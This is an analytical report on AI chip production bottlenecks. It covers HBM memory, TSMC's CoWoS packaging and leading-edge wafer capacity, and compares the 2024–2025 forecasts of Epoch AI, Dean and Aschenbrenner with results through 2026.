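HBM takes more wafer capacity per bit than ordinary DRAM because its vertical connections and wide interface take up space on each die, and one faulty die can spoil a whole stack. Chiam and colleagues estimate that it takes about three times as much. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the 2026 generation, and to rise again with HBM4E in 2027. A memory maker that gives up 12 units of ordinary memory to make HBM would get four units at a ratio of three, but three units at a ratio of four.

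Newer accelerators also contain more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin have 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. AMD's next generation also adds 50%, and Amazon's Trainium3 uses stacks of twelve dies, up from eight in its predecessor. Rubin's memory also takes nearly four times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, up from three times for Blackwell, so each Rubin GPU needs almost twice as much memory-wafer capacity as a Blackwell. Memory makers would have had to nearly double their HBM wafers just for Nvidia to sell the same number of GPUs.

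Speed requirements cut the supply further. Nvidia wants each data connection in the HBM4 it buys to carry about 11 gigabits a second, and memory makers had trouble reaching that speed at acceptable yields. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that SK hynix and Samsung were closer to doing so than Micron.

Spending on HBM rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron estimates used by Epoch AI. HBM absorbed most of the new DRAM capacity, and ordinary memory ran short. AI also increased demand for ordinary memory. Each central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems comes with 1,536 GB of it, three times the amount in the previous generation.

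The shortage then changed the memory makers' incentives. HBM had earned higher margins than ordinary DRAM, so they had reason to move wafers to it. But they had agreed on 2026 HBM prices in advance, while ordinary DRAM prices shot up. By March, Chiam and colleagues found, margins on ordinary memory had nearly matched or passed those on HBM. Accelerator makers that wanted more HBM would probably have to offer more than the contract price, and Chiam and colleagues expected this to affect negotiations for 2027. In July Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%.

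### Could weaker phone sales free enough memory?

High memory prices make phones and laptops more expensive, so people buy fewer of them, which frees some DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments in 2026 would free DRAM equal to about 7% of total DRAM demand, or nearly 80% of that year's demand for HBM.

That bit-for-bit comparison overstates the reserve, because HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per bit. The wafers behind those bits would yield only 20 to 27% of the year's HBM. Chiam and colleagues themselves expected shipments to fall by 10 to 15%. A 10% fall would free enough wafers for 8 to 11% more HBM, if memory makers converted all of them and had the equipment to stack the dies. They may have little left to convert, because Chiam and colleagues believe the memory makers' plans already assumed a decline of about this size.

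The same figures imply that HBM was about 9% of DRAM bits in 2026 but used 22 to 28% of the wafers. Memory makers could in principle have switched much more production from ordinary memory to HBM, but AI servers needed much of that ordinary memory too. Making more of both requires new cleanrooms, the dust-controlled floor space needed before installing chipmaking machines. Memory makers were short of this space, which takes years to build, unlike a packaging line.

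### Whether packaging or wafers were scarcer in 2026

In early 2026 the main shortage seemed to be moving from packaging to wafers. TSMC had described both as tight in October 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. In January TSMC named wafer supply as the main bottleneck for AI. In March Chiam and colleagues called CoWoS packaging "tight but easing" and 3-nanometre wafers the dominant limit, since all the main accelerator families were moving to that node at once. They argued that TSMC was planning its packaging capacity around its expected wafer supply, because packaging lines without dies to package would waste money.

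Wei was gloomier on the July call. "Our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth," he said. He added that packaging was "still in shortage mode" and that the gap was bigger.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Chiam and colleagues compared packaging supply with wafer supply, while Wei compared it with customer demand. On the same call, Wei also described the gap between supply and demand at 3 nanometres and below as very big. If TSMC builds just enough packaging for its wafers, as Chiam and colleagues say, customers who want more accelerators will reach the limits of both at about the same point.

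Sources still disagree about whether packaging was easing. Wei sees customers' orders, which outside analysts have to estimate, so his remark is good evidence that packaging was holding some customers back in July. But he was answering questions about Intel, and a severe shortage gave him a convenient reason not to worry about a competitor. Demand had also risen since March. TSMC raised its capital budget in July, mainly because customers wanted more. In one of the more optimistic forecasts, which TrendForce reported in June, investors put the CoWoS shortfall at about 20% and expected it to narrow only to 10% by the end of 2026.

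Packaging was still scarce in autumn 2026. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS and both of TSMC's newest nodes remained in short supply. In late October, the broadcaster SET News reported that the leading packaging firms were stretched and that orders were spilling over to smaller ones (三立新聞網, *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？*, 2026). Memory appears to have stayed expensive. Wei said on TSMC's October call that rising component prices were still hurting sales of consumer products (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026).

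TSMC was also considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, although the company had not confirmed it. The increase would probably do little to reduce demand. At 16 Blackwells per wafer, a 20% rise would add between $125 and $200 to the cost of a GPU that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. That range is based on two figures for the price of a CoWoS wafer. TrendForce reported about $10,000 in April, while dividing SemiAnalysis's estimate of TSMC's 2025 CoWoS revenue by Epoch AI's count of about 600,000 wafers suggests $14,000 to $16,000.

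## 2023 to 2025: forecasts of how many AI chips could be made by 2030

In 2024 and 2025, while packaging still limited AI chip output, several researchers estimated how many accelerators the industry could make by 2030. Most thought TSMC had plenty of wafers in reserve and expected packaging, memory or electricity to run short first. They disagreed about how long the reserve would last.

The forecasts use two units. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a chip that is 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

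### Growth at the pace of packaging

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate the largest training run would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as was used to train GPT-4. That run would need 16 million H100-equivalents running for six months at 40% of their top speed.

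Epoch AI started from sales forecasts of up to 2 million H100s in 2024. At 28 usable dies per wafer, making that many would take about 71,000 wafers a year, or roughly 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre output. TSMC was making an estimated 180,000 wafers a month at 3 and 5 nanometres combined, so Epoch AI looked for the limit on growth in packaging and memory. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity had been growing by 30 to 100% a year. TSMC planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026, and SK hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to rise at the same rate. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the number of GPU dies would grow by 30 to 100% a year and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's.

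Epoch AI assumed that total wafer output would grow by only 5 to 20% a year. Between 2014 and 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by about 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%. If capital spending grew by 50% a year and the ratio between the two growth rates stayed the same, capacity would grow by 27% a year, which is above Epoch AI's range.

Epoch AI gave each input a range of values. The table below uses a middle value for each, 60% a year for dies and 12% for wafers.

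| | GPU dies | Speed per die (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents made | Wafers needed | Share of 3 and 5 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.0 million | 1.0 | 2 million | 71,000 | 3% |
| 2026 | 5.1 million | 2.1 | 11 million | 183,000 | 7% |
| 2028 | 13.1 million | 4.3 | 56 million | 468,000 | 14% |
| 2030 | 33.6 million | 8.9 | 299 million | 1,198,000 | 28% |

Production from 2024 to the middle of 2030, plus the roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents that already existed, adds up to 380 million H100-equivalents. One company could not use them all for one training run. Epoch AI estimated that Google, the largest owner, held about a third of the world's AI computing power, and that a company would put about 80% of its chips into training. On those estimates, one company could use about 26% of the total for a training run, or 99 million, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of 100 million.

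An H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI expected training runs to last between two and nine months, and a little over four months is about 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds:

100 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ per second × 40% × 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI's central result for chips has an 80% confidence interval of 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

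The weakest assumption is the growth rate for dies, because it compounds. Over six years, growth of 30% a year multiplies output by 4.8, and growth of 100% a year multiplies it by 64. Epoch AI based this range on a short period of very fast expansion and on company plans that mostly ended in 2026. The top of the range is also hard to reconcile with its wafer assumptions. Doubling every year would mean 128 million dies in 2030, which would need 4.6 million wafers. That would be 71% of the year's wafers even if total output grew by 20% a year, whereas Epoch AI expected data-centre GPUs to take only about 20% of all wafers made up to 2030. It thought GPUs could plausibly dominate the newest nodes eventually, as Apple did when it took around 90% of 3-nanometre production in 2023, but it left this out of its main forecast.

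Epoch AI concluded that power would run short before chips. An H100 draws about 1,700 watts, including overheads. Even if chips became four times as efficient by 2030, 100 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 40 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected all AI data centres in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts by then, of which one company could use about 8 for a training run. It therefore put the largest feasible run at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. However, it thought power would be easier to expand than chip production with three to five years' notice.

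*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) applied the same growth range to chip production and estimated that between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips would be made in 2030. The largest supercomputer would need about 2 million of them if its chip count kept growing at its past rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of research on advanced AI, it may be possible to train a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's computing power by 2030. That would be about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, twice Epoch AI's central estimate for chips and ten times its estimate once power is included. Also according to the report, large AI companies can keep growing for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's AI chips. This would not increase the total number of chips.

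### The AI 2027 forecast

Packaging and memory also limit how fast production grows in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean calculated production from the total area of AI chips made, measured in H100-sized chips, and the computing power per unit of area.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-sized chips made | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
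| Computing power for the same area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100-equivalents made | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| H100-equivalents in existence at year end | 4 million | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

Dean expected packaging and HBM production lines to double every year, faster than the companies had announced. He divided this growth by 1.2 because packages and memory stacks were becoming harder to make, which left chip area growing by about 65% a year. He expected computing power per unit of area to improve by about 35% a year, in line with an earlier trend from Epoch AI. He raised the 2027 value from 2.2 to 2.4 because he assumed AI would help companies design specialised chips.

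Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometre production in 2023. He wrote that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it should take no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. Four doublings from 3% give 48% if TSMC adds no capacity, and 27% if capacity grows by 15% a year, the rate he mentioned. He also cited reports that the lines had sometimes run at only 70% of capacity. He concluded that wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production for the next three years. After 2027, he expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production from 65% a year to about 25%.

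Treating the two nodes as one pool was the weak point. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin GPUs to move from the 5-nanometre family to 3 nanometres in 2026. AI chip designers could then run out of 3-nanometre wafers while using a modest share of the two nodes' combined capacity, as happened at the hypothetical foundry in the first section when its AI customers changed nodes.

### How soon AI would need every wafer

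Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the reserve of wafers to run out much sooner than Epoch AI did. His forecast is in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected spending to double every year and estimated how many chips it would buy.

| | AI investment | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of 2024's leading-edge wafer capacity |
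|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 400% |

The wafer arithmetic is in a footnote. TSMC could make about 150,000 wafers a month at 5 nanometres and was heading for 100,000 at 3 nanometres, or 3 million a year in total. Another 150,000 or so a month at 7 nanometres would bring the total to 4.8 million a year. At 35 H100s per wafer, 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents take between 143,000 and 286,000 wafers. This is 5 to 10% of the total without 7 nanometres and 3 to 6% of the total with it. The shares in his table match the first range, so they leave out 7 nanometres.

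In 2028, 100 million H100-equivalents at 35 per wafer would take 2.9 million wafers, almost all of 2024's capacity of 3 million. This assumes that a wafer made in 2028 has the same computing power as one made in 2024. If computing power per wafer improved by 35% a year, as in Dean's forecast, the same output would need only about 860,000 wafers, or 29% of 2024's capacity. The spending Aschenbrenner forecasts could still use every wafer, but it would then buy more than three times as much computing power as his table shows. His spending forecast is an even larger assumption, because AI revenue would have to grow fast enough to justify trillions of dollars a year.

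Aschenbrenner agreed with Epoch AI that power was the tighter limit. He called packaging and memory the main near-term constraints on chips, but "comparatively 'easy' to scale" next to fabs. TSMC's revenue had roughly doubled in five years, and the company would have to expand at least twice as fast to meet AI demand in 2030. He estimated that this would take dozens of new fabs, each costing about $20 billion and processing 100,000 wafers a month. By his own figures, 400 million H100-equivalents a year would need about ten fabs. He thought the total cost, including memory, packaging and networking, could exceed $1 trillion. He considered this feasible and worried more that TSMC would not try, because it was planning for AI demand to grow by "only" 50% a year.

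### Skilled workers as a limit

More spending cannot quickly increase the number of experienced process engineers and technicians. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identified a shortage of skilled people as the bottleneck over the following decade. They concluded that manufacturing capacity alone was unlikely to allow a cumulative computing capacity of more than 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034, though a large expansion from current levels still seemed plausible to them. The abstract gives no number of workers, training times or growth rates, so it is hard to judge how strong the result is.

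The threshold is very high compared with the other forecasts. Suppose production started at 2 million H100s in 2024, the number of dies doubled every year and chips became 44% faster each year, the top of Epoch AI's range. If all the chips ran at full speed all the time, they would have performed about 10³⁴ operations by the end of 2034, which is 1% of 10³⁶. If Negele and colleagues mean total operations in this sense, their limit rules out only growth far beyond anything Epoch AI or Dean forecast. It matters mainly for scenarios in which transformative AI needs an enormous amount of computing power and gets it within ten years.

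### The forecasts side by side

| | Yearly growth assumed | AI's share of TSMC's leading-edge wafers | Result | What runs short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Spending doubles | 3 and 5 nm, relative to 2024 capacity: 5–10% in 2024, 25% in 2026, 100% in 2028 | Many hundreds of millions of H100-equivalents made in 2030 | Power; packaging and HBM at first, new fabs later |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 30–100% more dies, each 44% faster | About 20% of 3 and 5 nm wafers made up to 2030 | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one training run in 2030 | Power, then packaging and HBM |
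| Dean, April 2025 | 65% more chip area, 35% more computing power per area | 3 and 5 nm: at most 3% in 2023 and about 40% in 2027 | 60 million H100-equivalents made in 2027 | Packaging and HBM until 2027, then wafers |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | 30–100% more chips | Not given | 7.4–144 million chips made in 2030 | Not modelled |
| Negele and colleagues, 2025 | Not given | Not given | More than 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034 unlikely | Skilled workers |

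The results look very different partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's 100 million is the part of the world's chips available for one training run, while Dean's 60 million is a year's production. Their forecasts of yearly production are close. The middle values of Epoch AI's forecast give about 300 million H100-equivalents made in 2030. Dean's forecast ends in 2027, but extending it with the slower growth he expected afterwards gives about 290 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dean used Epoch AI's trend for chip efficiency and both relied on TSMC's packaging plans.

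### Chip output has grown slightly faster than the central forecasts

By late 2026 there were almost three years of results to compare with the forecasts. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The middle of Epoch AI's forecast implies 2.3-fold growth (1.6 × 1.44), and Dean's two rates imply 2.2-fold. These differences compound. At 2.5-fold growth, yearly production in 2030 would be 244 times its 2024 level, compared with 150 times at 2.3-fold.

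Growth was much faster in 2023, at about sixfold, as Nvidia introduced the H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in large numbers. Growth can also be uneven. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as the TPUs shipped in the previous quarter. Dean estimated that all the AI chips made in 2023 also had the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

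Dean's forecast for the total in existence is also close so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million. That count misses some chips because it covers only five large designers and sales since 2022 at the earliest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that most of its estimates for individual chips could also be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the 15 million grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the total would reach about 38 million, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total would reach 50 million.

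Spending has also kept up with the most aggressive forecast. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in May that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. Aschenbrenner had expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide.

### TSMC made many more wafers than Epoch AI expected

CoWoS capacity grew by around 159% in 2024, well above Epoch AI's range of 30 to 100% a year, and by 87% in 2025, within that range. Wafer output grew much faster in 2025 than Epoch AI had expected. The totals below are sums of the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI later made from TSMC's revenue.

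| TSMC wafers | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 712,000 | 1,278,000 | 79% |
| 5 nm | 1,533,000 | 2,168,000 | 41% |
| Both | 2,245,000 | 3,446,000 | 53% |

Epoch AI had forecast growth of 5 to 20% a year. Part of the difference comes from comparing whole years, because 3-nanometre production was still very low in early 2024. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, the combined output of both nodes rose by 30%. The estimates assume constant wafer prices. If TSMC raised prices, it made fewer wafers than the table shows, but prices would have had to rise by almost 30% in a year to bring 2025 growth down to 20%.

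Some of TSMC's 53% growth in 2025 may have come from using existing lines more fully. If some lines had been running at 70% of capacity, as in the reports Dean cited, filling them would have raised their output by 43% without new machines. TSMC can't repeat that gain once the lines are full, so the 2025 growth is poor evidence that it can keep expanding much faster than Epoch AI assumed. Nor does it yet refute 5 to 20% as a forecast of average growth up to 2030.

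### AI's share rose, and 3-nanometre wafers ran short early

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used 10 to 12% of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, depending on the method. The middle values for its 2024 forecast give about 5% for 2025. At Dean's growth rates, AI's share would rise from 3% in 2023 to only about 13% in 2027, even though his upper limit was 40%. Both forecasts therefore started too low or rose too slowly.

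Aschenbrenner's wafer forecast has done better, despite its rough arithmetic. A share of 10 to 12% in 2025 was about 380,000 to 460,000 wafers. TSMC forecast that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 82% a year. If AI's use of wafers grows at that rate in 2026, it will reach 700,000 to 840,000, which is 23 to 28% of the 3 million he counted as 2024's capacity, compared with the 25% he forecast. To reach the 100% he forecast for 2028, AI's use of wafers would have to grow by 87 to 99% a year from 2025, slightly faster than the rate TSMC forecast. Because TSMC is adding capacity, 3 million wafers would be less than its whole output by then.

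Annual growth of 82% in AI wafers and 2.5-fold in computing power implies that computing power per wafer rises about 37% a year. This check is rough because the two rates cover different periods, but it supports the improvements of 35 to 44% a year that Dean and Epoch AI assumed.

The forecasts were least accurate about when wafers would run short. By early 2026, both TSMC and Chiam and colleagues already saw wafers as the main limit, even though AI chips still used only a small part of combined 3- and 5-nanometre output. Dean had considered a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028, and Epoch AI had concluded from its model that total wafer output would have little effect on GPU production by 2030. The combined output figures hid the problem because phone and laptop makers already filled much of the 3-nanometre capacity when AI chip designers started using it.

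The prediction that power would run short before chips was right at first. CNAS found that power for data centres was the most common constraint on AI growth in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production was becoming the tightest constraint in 2026. But Epoch AI's forecast was about 2030, and power could become the tighter constraint again before then as new fabs and power stations open.

### What the results to 2026 leave open

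The good match on total output covers only the early years, when there were still unused wafers for AI chips and packaging was growing from a small base. Dean's forecast of a slowdown after 2027 matters far more for 2030. If chip area kept growing by 65% a year from his 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027, the industry would make 112 million in 2030. At 25% a year, it would make 49 million. Which rate is closer depends largely on how much of TSMC's announced capacity is running by then.

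## 2025: the share of wafers, packaging and revenue that AI chips took

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. The newer calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slightly lower shares. AI's share of TSMC's revenue, taken from the company's accounts, falls between the wafer and packaging shares. The table also compares the wafers used for AI chips with the capacity of all TSMC's fabs, old and new, which TSMC puts at more than 17 million wafers a year.

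| AI's share of | 2025 |
|---|---|
| TSMC's total wafer capacity | about 2% |
| World output of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers | 10–12% |
| TSMC's revenue | "high-teens" per cent |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% to over 90% |
| Spending on HBM | about 90% |

### How Epoch AI estimates supply

Epoch AI derives its wafer counts from TSMC's revenue. To include other manufacturers, it divides those counts by TSMC's share of world capacity at these nodes, which it assumes is 90%. This gives 2.49 million wafers for 2024 and 3.83 million for 2025.

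For the 12% figure, Epoch AI counts back 16 weeks, to September 2024 through August 2025. It approximates output in that period with a third of 2024's wafers and two thirds of 2025's:

⅓ × 2.49 million + ⅔ × 3.83 million ≈ 3.4 million

After allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI gives a range of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. At 12%, AI chips would account for 384,000 to 420,000 of them. The newer calculation, which uses a 10-week lag, gives AI chips about 10% of 3.83 million wafers, or about 383,000, nearly the same as the low end of that range.

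Packaging happens later, so Epoch AI counts back only eight weeks for CoWoS and HBM. It assumes that CoWoS capacity grew steadily between analysts' year-end estimates, which gives 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers for the period. It measures HBM in dollars and puts the market at $31.6 billion.

### How Epoch AI estimates what AI chips used

Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each designer sold by dividing revenue by estimated prices, with assumptions about the mix of products. Sales figures exclude chips made but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80% of the inventory was for AI GPUs and divides that amount by an estimated manufacturing cost per chip, such as $3,480 for an H200. It also assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips had reached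 packaging, and so had used CoWoS capacity and HBM as well as processor wafers, whereas it had assumed 50% for the 12% figure.

American export controls made this adjustment larger. They left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a GPU designed for China. Reuters reported that Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. If a wafer yields 44 good dies (70% of 63), these GPUs took about 31,000 wafers, or 8% of AI's yearly total, although Nvidia's suppliers made some of the GPUs in late 2024.

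Google and Amazon rely on partners to manage production, so their accounts don't show unfinished chips. Epoch AI instead estimates these by working backward from the companies' projected chip sales for early 2026. It projects sales of 441,000 Google TPUs, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000. Epoch AI made no inventory adjustment for either company in the analysis behind the 12% figure, and probably undercounted both.

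Nvidia dominates the results:

| | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 | All four designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3- to 5-nanometre wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | about 87% |
| HBM, by value | 45.6% | 69.3% | about 90% |

Nvidia's share of HBM rose fastest because its new GPUs carried far more memory. A Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB in an H100. Chinese companies had also stockpiled HBM in late 2024, before American export controls took effect, and bought much less afterwards.

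### How wrong the wafer share could be

Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a low, middle and high value. It then recalculates the shares 10,000 times, each time picking a random value for every input. It reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

Besides its price range for 3-nanometre wafers, Epoch AI gives a price range of $16,000 to $19,000 for 5-nanometre wafers and a range of 85 to 95% for TSMC's share of world capacity. Setting these three inputs alone to their extremes puts total supply in 2025 between 3.3 and 4.6 million wafers. If AI chips used 383,000 of them, their share was roughly 8 to 12%.

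Yield has a larger effect on the wafer estimate. If 383,000 wafers corresponds to an average die yield of 70%, a yield of 85% would reduce the number to 315,000, and a yield of 50% would raise it to 536,000. These two figures are 8% and 14% of the central supply estimate. The share could be as low as 7% if every input were at the extreme that lowers it, or as high as 16% if every input were at the extreme that raises it.

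The simulation rarely produces such extremes because it draws each input independently, so most errors cancel out. The errors would not cancel if Epoch AI had overestimated every chip's yield. The simulation also can't correct a wrong assumption about what a company's inventory contains.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that quarterly figures are less reliable than annual ones because they depend heavily on when Nvidia built up its inventory and on the manufacturing lag. The *FAQ* gives a lag of 12 weeks for processor dies, but the *Methodology* uses 10.

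Outside estimates for packaging and memory are fairly close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and JP Morgan estimates 52,000. The gap is wider for Google's TPUs, with Epoch AI at 81,000 and JP Morgan at 96,000, although JP Morgan's figure may include other chips that Broadcom designs. TrendForce's estimates for the four companies add up to 95% of HBM spending, compared with Epoch AI's 90%. None of these comparisons covers AI's use of processor wafers, which matters most for how far AI chip production could still expand. TSMC's revenue provides a partial check.

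### Nvidia overtook Apple as TSMC's largest customer

TSMC's revenue grew by 36% in 2025 to $122 billion. AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of that revenue, Wei said on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In TSMC's breakdown by type of product, high-performance computing made up 58% of revenue and smartphones 29%.

High-performance computing includes AI accelerators, but also chips for PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and mobile-phone base stations. Accelerators bring in about a third of the category's revenue, and the other chips bring in about 40% of TSMC's total revenue. Some of those other sales also depend on AI, since AI data centres need networking chips and ordinary processors.

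The smartphone category doesn't correspond to Apple's orders either, because it includes processors for Android phones and leaves out Apple's Mac and iPad chips, which fall under TSMC's description of high-performance computing.

Two customers, again unnamed, each provided at least 10% of revenue, according to TSMC:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | NT$352 billion (12%) | NT$727 billion (19%) | +106% |
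| Customer B | NT$624 billion (22%) | NT$645 billion (17%) | +3% |

At the year's average exchange rate, customer A paid TSMC about $23.3 billion in 2025 and customer B paid about $20.7 billion. The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* identifies customer A as Nvidia. Jensen Huang said on a podcast that Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer, according to MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer*. Customer B is almost certainly Apple, since no other company is known to have spent so much at TSMC in 2024. Even if Apple bought only phone chips, other companies' phone chips would have made up another 12% of TSMC's revenue.

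Analysts had expected Nvidia to overtake Apple later. *The Reordering To AI/HPC* (Bajarin, 2026) forecast in January that this would happen in 2026, with Nvidia spending about $33 billion and Apple $27 billion. Its growth rates imply that each spent about $22.5 billion in 2025. SemiAnalysis had put Apple's 2025 spending higher, at $24 billion. If customer B is Apple, both estimates of Apple's spending were too high.

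### Comparing AI's wafers with its revenue

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used 12% of advanced wafers, but AI provided a high-teens percentage of TSMC's total revenue. Wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres brought in about $63.5 billion, or half of that total, so 12% of them would provide only about 6% of it. Either most of TSMC's AI revenue came from something other than these wafers, or AI chips used more of them than Epoch AI estimates.

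Most accelerators sold in 2025 used the 5-nanometre family of processes. At Epoch AI's middle price of $17,500 a wafer, 400,000 wafers cost $7.0 billion, which matches its estimate of what the four designers spent on processor wafers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they spent another $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging. The table uses 17 to 19% for "high-teens".

| | Amount | Share of TSMC's revenue |
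|---|---|---|
| 400,000 processor wafers at $17,500 | $7.0 billion | 6% |
| CoWoS packaging | $8.3 billion | 7% |
| Total from Epoch AI's estimates | $15.3 billion | 13% |
| AI accelerator revenue reported by TSMC | $20.7–23.2 billion | 17–19% |
| Unexplained | $5.4–7.9 billion | 4–6% |

Packaging explains more of AI's revenue than the processor wafers do, but together they account for only two thirds to three quarters of it.

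More packaging revenue could not close the gap by itself. TSMC's advanced packaging brought in a little over $12 billion in total, and some of that came from Apple's InFO packaging rather than AI chips. Even counting all of it as AI revenue would leave a gap of $1.5 billion to $4 billion.

Accelerators from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track explain some of the rest. If all the CoWoS capacity that Epoch AI could not assign to the four companies had gone to similar chips, TSMC would have earned about $2.3 billion more from AI. That is an upper limit, since some of the capacity was probably idle.

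Higher wafer prices explain little of the gap. At $19,000 each, the top of Epoch AI's range for 5 nanometres, 400,000 wafers would cost only $0.6 billion more. AI customers would have had to pay $31,000 to $37,000 a wafer to close the whole gap. Lower yields could matter more, because at 50% instead of 70%, making the same number of chips would take another 160,000 wafers, worth $2.8 billion. TSMC's figure may also include dies from older nodes, which Epoch AI doesn't count, and fees for masks and testing.

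Together these corrections could close the gap, but only if nearly all of them went in the same direction. That suggests Epoch AI's estimate of AI's wafer use is more likely too low than too high. If the entire gap consisted of 5-nanometre wafers that Epoch AI missed, AI chips would have used 710,000 to 850,000 wafers, or 19 to 22% of the 2025 total.

Nvidia's payments to TSMC also suggest that Epoch AI may have underestimated how many wafers Nvidia's AI GPUs used. Its estimates imply 283,000 processor wafers, worth about $5.0 billion, and 377,000 CoWoS wafers, worth $4.5 billion to $6.4 billion. Together that is less than half of the $23.3 billion that customer A paid TSMC. If those estimates are right, the rest went on gaming GPUs, networking chips and other products, which brought in only 20 to 30% of Nvidia's revenue. That is possible, because AI GPUs sell for many times what they cost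 to make and the other products have lower margins.

### A small share does not mean that wafers were plentiful

Epoch AI concludes from the contrast between these shares that packaging and memory, rather than processor wafers, limited AI chip production in 2025. But the wafer share alone can't show that wafers weren't a limit. If AI chips use 12% of a foundry's wafers, the foundry might be full, with phone and laptop chips using the rest, or half its production lines might be idle. If it is full, AI designers can get more wafers only if another customer gives some up or the foundry expands.

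TSMC's newest lines were closer to the first case. TSMC said its gross margin rose to 59.9% in 2025 partly because its production lines were fuller, and in January 2026 Wei called capacity "very tight". Culpium reported that month that Apple had to fight for capacity. At the end of 2025, TSMC also held NT$190 billion, about $6 billion, that customers had paid to reserve production, though it doesn't say which customers.

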